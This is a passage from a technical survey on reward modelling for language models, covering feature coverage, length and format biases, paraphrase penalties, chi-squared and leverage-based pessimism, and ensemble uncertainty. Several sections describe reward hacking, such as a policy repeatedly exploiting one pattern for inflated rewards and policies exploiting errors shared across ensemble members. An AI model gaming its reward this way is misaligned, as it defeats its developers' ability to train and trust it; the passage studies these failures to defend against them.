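*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) measured the spread of features more directly, by reporting the effective rank of a reward model for image editing. Effective rank is a count of directions that is high when variation is spread evenly among them. After training on rankings alone, it was about 47. Adding training on written evaluations raised it to about 92 and also improved benchmark results. Low rank makes a reward easier to estimate, but the lower-rank model here performed worse, perhaps because training on rankings had discarded useful distinctions. These figures describe variation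 among outputs, but coverage depends on variation within compared pairs, which could be lower.

Concentrated variation also means that other directions have high leverage. This would explain why fits to the two halves of Eldagla and colleagues' dataset gave similar predictions on held-out pairs but different weights, since errors along those directions hardly affect accuracy on such pairs.

Language models have a related low-rank structure before any reward training. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables of logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Each table had a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. For OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value, which measures the strength of the i-th direction, was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). An exponent above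 ½ means that a fixed number of directions can approximate a table of any size to a given accuracy. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, below ½, so this property is learned.

The fixed number can still be very large. If the exponent of 0.536 held exactly for tables of unlimited size, about 8,600 directions would account for half of the sum of squared entries, but 90% would require about 40 trillion. The structure is still strong enough to be useful. Golowich and colleagues wrote a target text as a linear combination of unrelated texts, then generated a continuation by querying the model only on those other texts. This worked better than several baselines, even when the other texts were random sequences of tokens. Linear relations between texts can therefore extend to continuations that weren't used to find them.

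Low-rank logits do not imply a low-rank reward, because logits describe which text is likely, not which text people prefer. The two are more closely related in DPO, where the difference between the logits of the trained and reference policies determines the implicit reward for one-token responses. If both policies' logits have rank k, this difference has rank at most 2k. This limits the rewards the policy can express but does not ensure that they are correct.

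How the data are collected also matters. Golowich and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning low-rank language models from logit queries, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn all such models from samples alone. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) continues this line of work. A reward learner with a fixed set of comparisons cannot make logit queries.

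### Uncovered directions, wrong models and merged responses

A reward model may give a bad score for at least three reasons. The comparisons may not vary along the relevant direction. The features may contain the right information, but the true reward may not be linear in them. Or φ may give nearly the same vector to responses that people tell apart. If two hidden states are ε apart, a head with weights of length B can separate their rewards by at most B · ε, regardless of the labels.

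Dong and colleagues derive a formula that separates merging from another modelling error. For a given pair, let p be the proportion of people who prefer the first response. Let q be the average of p over all pairs that φ cannot distinguish from this one, and let s be the reward model's prediction. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest that any predictor could achieve, is then exactly

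average of KL(p ‖ q) + average of KL(q ‖ s).

The first term measures the information that φ loses by merging responses. The second measures how badly the reward fits the preferences that remain after this merging. Part of the second term may be unavoidable, because no reward can represent cyclic preferences.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, where two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁. If φ merges y₁ and y₃, all the average preferences become 50%. A constant reward fits these perfectly, so the entire loss of 0.057 nats per comparison of different responses comes from merging. If φ separates all three responses, merging causes no loss, but the best reward is still constant because the preferences form a cycle. The loss is again 0.057 nats, now entirely in the second term.

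They describe a tradeoff in which finer features reduce the first term but can increase the second. In their experiments on jokes, sushi rankings and synthetic data, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. However, finer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a reward function need not use the extra distinctions. Any increase in the total must therefore come from how the rewards were fitted or restricted.

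Both terms are averages over the distribution of compared responses, so neither reveals an uncovered direction. One can test for merging by fitting a new head to the same frozen features, using labels for the distinction that may have been lost. If the new head predicts these labels well, φ contains the information, and the fault lies in the original weights or in the comparisons used to fit them.

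Luo and colleagues' principal directions provide such a test. On their smaller reward model, the trained head identified the more humorous or entertaining response 69.0% of the time, while the best of the top 100 directions did so 96.4% of the time. For user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%. Luo and colleagues selected the best direction using the test data, which inflates its accuracy. But with about 80 examples, the best of 100 uninformative directions, each tried with both signs, would reach only about 65%. The features therefore distinguished these responses, but the trained head did not use the distinction.

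### Length and format

Reward models often favour long answers. Length varies within most pairs, so the length direction is usually well covered, but people may prefer longer answers only because they contain more useful content. Suppose that content adds 1 to the reward per unit, length adds nothing, and within-pair differences in the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. If φ contains both, adding one unit of length while holding content constant has a leverage of about 3.2. With 20,000 comparisons, the standard error of length's effect is about 0.05, so the learner can tell that length adds nothing to the reward.

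If φ omits content, length acts as a proxy for it and gets a weight of about 0.95. Padding an answer by one unit raises its fitted reward by about 0.95 without improving the answer. The leverage is only 1, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. A length bias that persists in a large dataset may therefore be due to missing or wrong features. It may also reflect curvature, if people like more detail only up to a point.

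Simple corrections do not always help. *BaseReward* (2025) divided the reward by the logarithm of the response length to counter a bias towards longer responses, but this alone did not improve on the unmodified model. This may be because length correlates with qualities people value, or because the benchmarks share the bias. When φ contains the right features, training a new head may be enough. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of other neural networks in which retraining only the last layer, on data without a misleading correlation, made the networks much more robust to that correlation.

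A test of answer format gives clearer evidence. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that every mathematics pair in RewardBench has the correct solution's final answer in a box and the incorrect solution's under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%. If the reward margins are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the swap, format affected the reward a little under half as much as correctness did.

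The model still ranked most pairs correctly after the swap, so merging is not the main problem here. A more likely cause is training data in which format and correctness usually go together. Pairs that differ in only one would separate the two effects. Format could also explain some of the 98.8% accuracy that Razin and colleagues report for linear heads trained on mathematics, since their test used the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, which have the same artifact.

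### Paraphrases and other changes that preserve the ranking

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations that should leave the ranking of two responses unchanged, such as paraphrasing, typing errors, extra quotation marks and shorter variable names in code. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some fell below chance. The conventional reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

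In these cases φ separates responses that people would treat as equivalent, which is the opposite fault to merging. This is harmless if the head gives the difference zero weight, but ordinary comparison data seldom include two wordings of the same answer, so the labels do little to keep that weight at zero.

The researchers trained a new model on numerical ratings and added a penalty for scoring a response differently from its paraphrase:

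α · (r(x, y) − r(x, paraphrase of y))².

With fixed features, the penalty acts like extra comparisons in which both wordings are equally good, so it covers the directions in which paraphrasing changes φ. The table shows accuracy before and after the transformations.

| Test category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | With penalty, original | With penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
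| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy in every category, including under transformations unlike anything in the training data. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped less. This supports the view that many of these failures come from uncovered directions, and that different changes of form move φ in partly similar ways. For paraphrases themselves, the loss fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but rose slightly on reasoning.

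Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 2 to 6 points. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting raises scores on the original test, so part of this accuracy may have come from artifacts. The penalty may also have removed distinctions that people care about, since it acted on the whole network and could bring hidden states closer together. But it improved the selection of responses. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, or its picks were used as training data, a language model judge preferred the penalized model's results in up to 59% of cases.

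### Nonsense and missing questions

Some responses are so unlike the data that their scores depend heavily on the pretrained network. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token response with several reward models and compared the rankings. Models with similar positions on RewardBench tended to rank tokens similarly. A shared base model also appeared to make the rankings more alike, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). One would expect the base model to have this influence in uncovered directions, where the result of training depends on the starting point.

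Responses that exploit a reward model during training may be recognizable even when the reward model scores them highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that repeatedly used one pattern to obtain inflated rewards until training collapsed. Groups of eight such responses differed clearly from eight normal ones in the policy's hidden states. The reward model has its own hidden states, which might not separate the two kinds of response. If they do, training only a new linear head on preference comparisons that include the exploitative responses could teach the reward model to score them lower.

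A reward model's scores can also depend too little on the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) took 4 to 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, ranked them with a reward model, and then altered the input. Of the changes tested, deleting the question changed the ranking least. Poor coverage could explain this, because if both solutions in every training pair address the question, the comparisons never test whether a response answers what was asked. But a full solution often repeats enough of the problem for a reader to check it without the question, so stable rankings do not prove that φ lacks the necessary interaction features. A better test would pair a correct answer to the question with an equally well-written answer to a different question.

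## Penalties based on feature distance and on response probability

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty proportional to leverage, which measures how far a policy moves in feature directions that the comparisons barely cover. Developers of language models more often subtract a KL penalty, which measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the reference policy. Both penalties make a policy more conservative, but for the same response one can be large and the other small.

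### What each penalty measures

For a policy π, the KL penalty is

β · average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The chi-squared penalty drops the logarithm:

β · average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x).

This average ratio is the number M from the discussion of reward classes, with π₀ as the data distribution. Neither formula contains features. The leverage penalty is

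f · √((ψ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(ψ(π) − v)),

which contains no response probabilities except through the policy's average features ψ(π).

The earlier dataset of 20,000 comparisons illustrates the difference. The two answers in each comparison differ by one worked example or one citation, but never in their number of jokes. Suppose the fitted reward scores one kind of answer 1 higher than all others, which tie. In the first case, the favoured answer has a worked example and a citation, and π₀ produces it once in 10,000 tries. In the second, it has a joke, and π₀ produces it 20% of the time. No comparison tested jokes, so the joke's high score is an accident of training. The table shows how often the best policy gives the favoured answer when β is 0.1. The last two columns are for the KL penalty plus either a chi-squared penalty of half that weight (β/2 times the average ratio) or a leverage penalty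 of two standard errors. The baseline v is the average feature vector of π₀.

| Favoured answer | Under π₀ | Leverage | KL | KL and chi-squared | KL and leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example and citation | 0.01% | 2 | 69% | 0.09% | 56% |
| Joke | 20% | ∞ | over 99.9% | 98% | 20% |

The chi-squared penalty almost rules out the first answer because it is rare under π₀, even though the data cover its features well. It barely limits jokes, because π₀ tells them often. The leverage penalty lets the policy adopt the rare answer but prevents any change in the share of jokes.

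The joke case can arise only if the comparisons were filtered or did not come from π₀. If both responses in each pair were independent draws from π₀, 32% of the pairs would differ in whether they contain a joke. When pairs are drawn this way, the leverage of ψ(π) − ψ(π₀) is at most √((M − 1)/2) for any feature map, because K has this value for an unrestricted reward class and restricting the class never raises K. A policy with a small chi-squared divergence from π₀ therefore has low leverage. A policy with low leverage can still have a large chi-squared divergence, as in the rare-answer example.

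### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a chi-squared penalty implements pessimism and a KL penalty does not. Suppose that both responses in each pair come from π₀, and let ε be the typical error of the fitted reward differences on such pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fitted advantage of π over π₀ is off by at most ε√M. For any β above 0,

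ε√M ≤ βM + ε²/(4β).

The fitted value minus βM is therefore a lower bound on the true value, up to the constant ε²/(4β). This constant is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy scores highest, and the learner never has to compute an uncertainty.

The argument fails for KL because M can be huge when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier example, a policy within 1 nat of π₀ gives one response a ratio of about 490 million, and M exceeds 24 million.

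The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's reward β · log z with β · (z + log z), where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can't be recovered from a probability of zero. For large z, the new reward grows in proportion to z, so a response needs a far higher reward to gain as much probability as it would under DPO.

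With a suitable β, the loss relative to a comparator is at most proportional to

V · e^(2R) · √(M · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

R is the range of the true reward, V bounds the reward differences that the policies can express, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This class must contain the best policy under the regularized objective, which is another form of realizability. The factor e^(2R) corresponds to 1/γ in the linear guarantee. The best β depends on M, which differs between comparators. Setting β without knowing M gives a bound with M in place of √M.

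A structured reward class lowers log |Π| but leaves M unchanged. The guarantee therefore still requires response-space coverage, and it does not extend to a comparator that slightly rewords every answer, even if that comparator's features are perfectly covered.

In one problem that Huang and colleagues construct, DPO's loss shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β, while χPO's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Increasing n from 1,000 comparisons to a million halves DPO's loss and divides χPO's by about 32.

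They also compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. The table gives win rates after training.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally well at their best settings, but long training or a small β harms χPO much less. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO regularizes more strongly because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL term.

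### Fast rates and where the coverage goes

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that a chi-squared penalty removes the need for coverage. A policy's score is its average reward minus 1/η times its divergence from π₀, so 1/η corresponds to β. The main analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, and the paper extends it to comparisons.

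With a KL penalty, their algorithm first lowers each fitted reward by a multiple of

D(x, y) = the largest value of |g(x, y) − h(x, y)| / (typical difference between g and h on the data),

where g and h range over the reward class. For a linear reward, D is the leverage of φ(x, y), computed from the features themselves. For a table of rewards, D² is one over the probability of the prompt and response in the data. To come within ε of the best regularized value, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to η · D² · log N/ε, with D² averaged over the best policy's responses and N measuring the size of the reward class. A lower bound of the same form, with the largest density ratio of the best policy in place of D², shows that some such factor is unavoidable.

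The loss is at most η times the average squared reward error under some policy between the best one and the learned one, and the data may not cover this intermediate policy. But if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it underrates every response, moving from the best policy to the learned one shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is then highest under the best policy, so the data only need to cover that policy.

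When Zhao and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty, they need neither pessimism nor coverage. The number of samples they need is proportional to η · log N/ε for any data drawn from π₀. They explain that the penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned policy close to π₀.

Coverage returns once we ask about reward alone. The chi-squared divergence of a comparator is (M − 1)/2, so a policy within ε of the best regularized value loses at most

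ε + (M − 1)/(2η)

in average reward relative to that comparator. To bring the second term down to ε, the learner must set η to (M − 1)/(2ε). The number of samples is then proportional to (M − 1) · log N/(2ε²), which has the same dependence on M and ε as the theorem of Huang and colleagues. The regularized objective had excused the learner from matching policies far from π₀.

A learner can also use KL and leverage together. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies conservative reward estimates under a KL-regularized objective. It assumes that the reward is exactly θ · φ(x, y), with known features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B. Leverage accounts for uncertainty about θ, while the KL term addresses problems that would remain even if the reward were known exactly. For example, a policy that only maximizes reward loses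 diversity, and one that maximizes a safety reward may refuse every question. Zhao and colleagues put the sample requirement of the earlier analysis at d/ε², compared with 1/ε in their own.

### Last-layer uncertainty and reward covariance

The theorems above do not show that a penalty computed from a neural reward model is large where the reward is wrong. The penalty might instead be large when the input is unusual or when training has run for a long time.

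Zhang and colleagues tested a leverage penalty on language models in 2024. Their method, AdvPO, maximizes the worst-case reward, relative to a set of reference responses, over an ellipsoid of last-layer weights. The inner minimization has a closed form, which gives a penalty of b times the leverage of the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference responses. This is the penalty of Zhu and colleagues with a different choice of v, except that its matrix is built from raw features.

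To check the uncertainty score, they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model (the proxy) on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They then trained a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded its responses every 10 steps. Uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both TL;DR and Anthropic HH, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well on TL;DR.

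This is encouraging but weak evidence. During PPO training, the policy moves away from the data and the gap widens, so almost any measure of distance from the starting point would correlate with the gap. A more demanding test would check whether, among responses from the same stage of training, those with higher leverage are more overrated.

In the practical test, judges using GPT-4 and human labels preferred AdvPO to plain PPO on TL;DR by 75% to 18%. Much of this margin came from the good reference summaries, since AdvPO won by 55% to 39% against a version of PPO that also used them. On Anthropic HH, AdvPO won by 31% to 20% against plain PPO and by 35.5% to 25% against the version with references. AdvPO also beat a method that used the same uncertainty score but penalized each response separately, by 67% to 30% on TL;DR. This is consistent with the fact that the leverage of an average never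 exceeds the average leverage.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, replace the KL limit with one that depends on errors in the reward. They treat the fitted rewards as the true rewards plus normally distributed noise with covariance matrix S, and define risk as the probability that the trained policy is no better than π₀. For small changes of policy, they prove that limiting

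(π − π₀)ᵀS(π − π₀)

gives the lowest risk of any quadratic limit. If the reward is linear and compared responses have similar rewards, the covariance of the weight errors is about 4Σ⁻¹/n. The expression is then 4/n times the squared leverage of ψ(π) − ψ(π₀), so the covariance limit and the leverage penalty agree on which policies are far from π₀.

The practical version, RAPO, uses an ensemble to estimate a separate variance for each response and ignores correlations. It subtracts a weighted average reward for the prompt from each reward, divides by the variance, and trains with the ordinary KL limit. Banerjee and colleagues used twenty Llama-3.2-1B reward models and a separate gold model. The table shows how often the trained policy was worse than π₀ under the gold reward, for the tightest and loosest KL limits. The variance penalty, a simpler method, subtracts 0.1 times the ensemble variance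 from the reward.

| Policy | Limit | PPO | Variance penalty | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

Disagreement in the ensemble evidently carried some information about error, since using it reduced harm as measured by a reward model outside the ensemble. But the variance penalty used the same kind of information and did little better than plain PPO, so how a method uses the variance matters a great deal. These figures don't show how much the policies improved. The theory assumes noise centred on the true reward, which rules out any error that all the reward models share.

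### Overlap and unfamiliarity scores

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, PURM, that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Its uncertainty score is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and a common standard deviation s, the overlap is exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8s²)).

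This formula can increase the lead of a response that the reward model has overrated. Suppose that all recent responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same standard deviation and a mean of 4 has an overlap of only 0.14 with them, while their overlap with one another is 1. PURM subtracts 10 times the overlap, so the new response's lead grows from 4 to about 12.6. In practice, the overlap score still worked better than the standard deviation alone.

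The researchers tested the uncertainty score with noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as expected. Uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions and texts in Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. Neither test shows that the score identifies responses with wrong rewards. On RewardBench, PURM ranked 96.3% of reasoning pairs correctly, almost the same as its 96.4% on chat, so unfamiliar subject matter does not necessarily make rewards less accurate. A better test would use the benchmark's difficult chat pairs, of which PURM ranked only 50.2% correctly.

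A Qwen2.5-3B policy trained with PURM reached a highest win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o's answers, compared with 49.1% for a standard reward model, and its performance peaked after 960 steps instead of 640. Making PURM's penalty five times as large stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to best-of-n sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to predict a hidden state of a frozen reward model, using only responses that the language model wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The penalty for a new response is the squared prediction error. It uses no preference labels, so it does not reflect which feature directions people's comparisons covered. It measures how far a response is from the language model's usual answers in feature space, so a new wording with familiar features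 need not be penalized.

They sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy with 512 responses on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of other reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
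| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples, so the penalty both prevented the decline and improved on that peak. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward worked best, so familiarity predicted correctness better than the reward model did. That is useful, but it differs from detecting the reward model's errors. If the penalty had mainly detected those errors, combining it with the reward should have beaten using the penalty alone.

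Two examples from Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty may respond to a solution's format. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That solution lacked the required format for the final answer. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. A policy that learned to give wrong answers in the familiar format might therefore escape the penalty.

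Larger predictors that reproduced the hidden states more accurately led to worse response selection, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Predicting the reward model's own features gave 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.9% for predicting a random network's features at the same penalty weight.

Yu and colleagues argue that chi-squared penalties for best-of-n are too conservative because they treat all improbable responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. The rare answer with a worked example and a citation illustrates this criticism.

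### Agreement between models that share features

Ensembles are another way to estimate uncertainty, but reward models built on the same features share errors. Suppose several linear heads use one frozen φ, and each learns from its own resample of the comparisons. If compared responses have similar rewards, the heads' predictions for a feature difference u have a standard deviation of about 2 · leverage/√n. Their disagreement is then a noisy estimate of leverage and, like leverage, doesn't detect a wrong model. In the example with a curved reward and 20,000 comparisons, all the heads would estimate the most detailed answer's lead at about 3.2, although the true lead is 0.

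Disagreement between heads can be zero even where leverage is infinite. Gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged in uncovered directions, so if all the heads start from zero, they all assign zero value to a joke, although its leverage is infinite. Heads that start from random weights disagree, but the amount depends on the size of those weights, not on what people might prefer.

Training separate networks helps because it gives each member its own features. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both did better than single reward models, but even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because policies still exploited some errors that were similar across all members. Different pretraining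 runs can vary φ, but the members still learn from the same comparisons, so if those comparisons favor a habit, every member will learn to reward it.

Later work has tried to make ensembles more efficient or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys this work, including several linear heads on a shared backbone, averages of the parameters of different reward models, and ensembles built with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. One comparison it cites found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. This would be expected if shared features are the main weakness, because LoRA lets each member change φ. In the PURM experiments, ensembles of five reward models delayed the peak from 640 to 896 steps, but their highest win rates were 47.0% to 50.3%, about the same as for a single model.

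Raw disagreement can also mislead because a reward is defined only up to a constant for each prompt. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models in the same way and measured how much their scores varied on RewardBench. For reasoning problems, the variance of the chosen response's score averaged 4.71, but nearly all of this disagreement cancelled when they subtracted the rejected response's score, leaving an average variance of 0.09. An uncertainty score should therefore use differences between responses to the same prompt, for the same reason that Σ does.

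Even disagreement about reward differences does not reliably increase with error. In the same test, the variance of these differences averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat and 0.80 on difficult chat, where reward models usually make many more mistakes. For instance, the standard reward model in the PURM experiments was right on 94.7% of ordinary chat pairs and 48.8% of difficult ones. The reward differences may be smaller on difficult pairs, which would also reduce their variance. But a penalty based on this variance would still be smaller where the reward is less reliable.

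### Doing without pessimism

Some recent theory suggests that learners may not need an uncertainty penalty. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies a learner that fits the reward by maximum likelihood to comparisons of responses drawn from π₀. Kang judges the learner only by the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, and proves that the learner's expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

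The proof assumes that the reward class is compact and contains the true reward. It also requires every reward in the class to have a single best response to each prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin. A linear class that includes zero weights violates this, because zero weights make all responses tie. The proof considers only responses to which π₀ gives a positive probability, which excludes almost nothing for a typical language model.

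The four-response example is consistent with this result because the share of informative comparisons in that example shrinks as the dataset grows. When pairs come from a fixed π₀, every response with positive probability eventually appears in the data.

How long this takes depends on a constant in the exponent, which in turn depends on the smallest gap in expected log-likelihood between the true reward and any reward in the class that picks a worse response. Suppose the class contains two rewards that differ only on one response, which π₀ produces once in a million tries, and that this response is the best under one of them. On average, it takes about 500,000 comparisons for that response to appear. Kang's bound requires far more comparisons. With pairwise comparisons and centred rewards between −5 and 5, it requires at least 9 trillion each time the loss is to fall by a factor of e.

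In a structured reward class, the gap can be large even if the best response is very rare, because rewards that disagree about that response must also disagree about common pairs. The constant therefore includes the coverage condition that is explicit in pessimistic guarantees. Kang's simulation did not test a difficult case, since it used six equally likely responses and a reward with 25 unknown weights. The loss was close to zero within 1,000 comparisons.

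For the full KL-regularized policy, Kang cites an earlier result that the greedy learner's regularized loss shrinks as 1/n. The KL penalty provides some coverage because, if fitted rewards lie between −B and B, a response's probability under the policy is at most e^(2B/β) times its probability under π₀. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 490 million. A greedy learner can therefore have a guarantee for every such policy without subtracting a measure of uncertainty, but a guarantee based on this limit alone may require an impractical amount of data.
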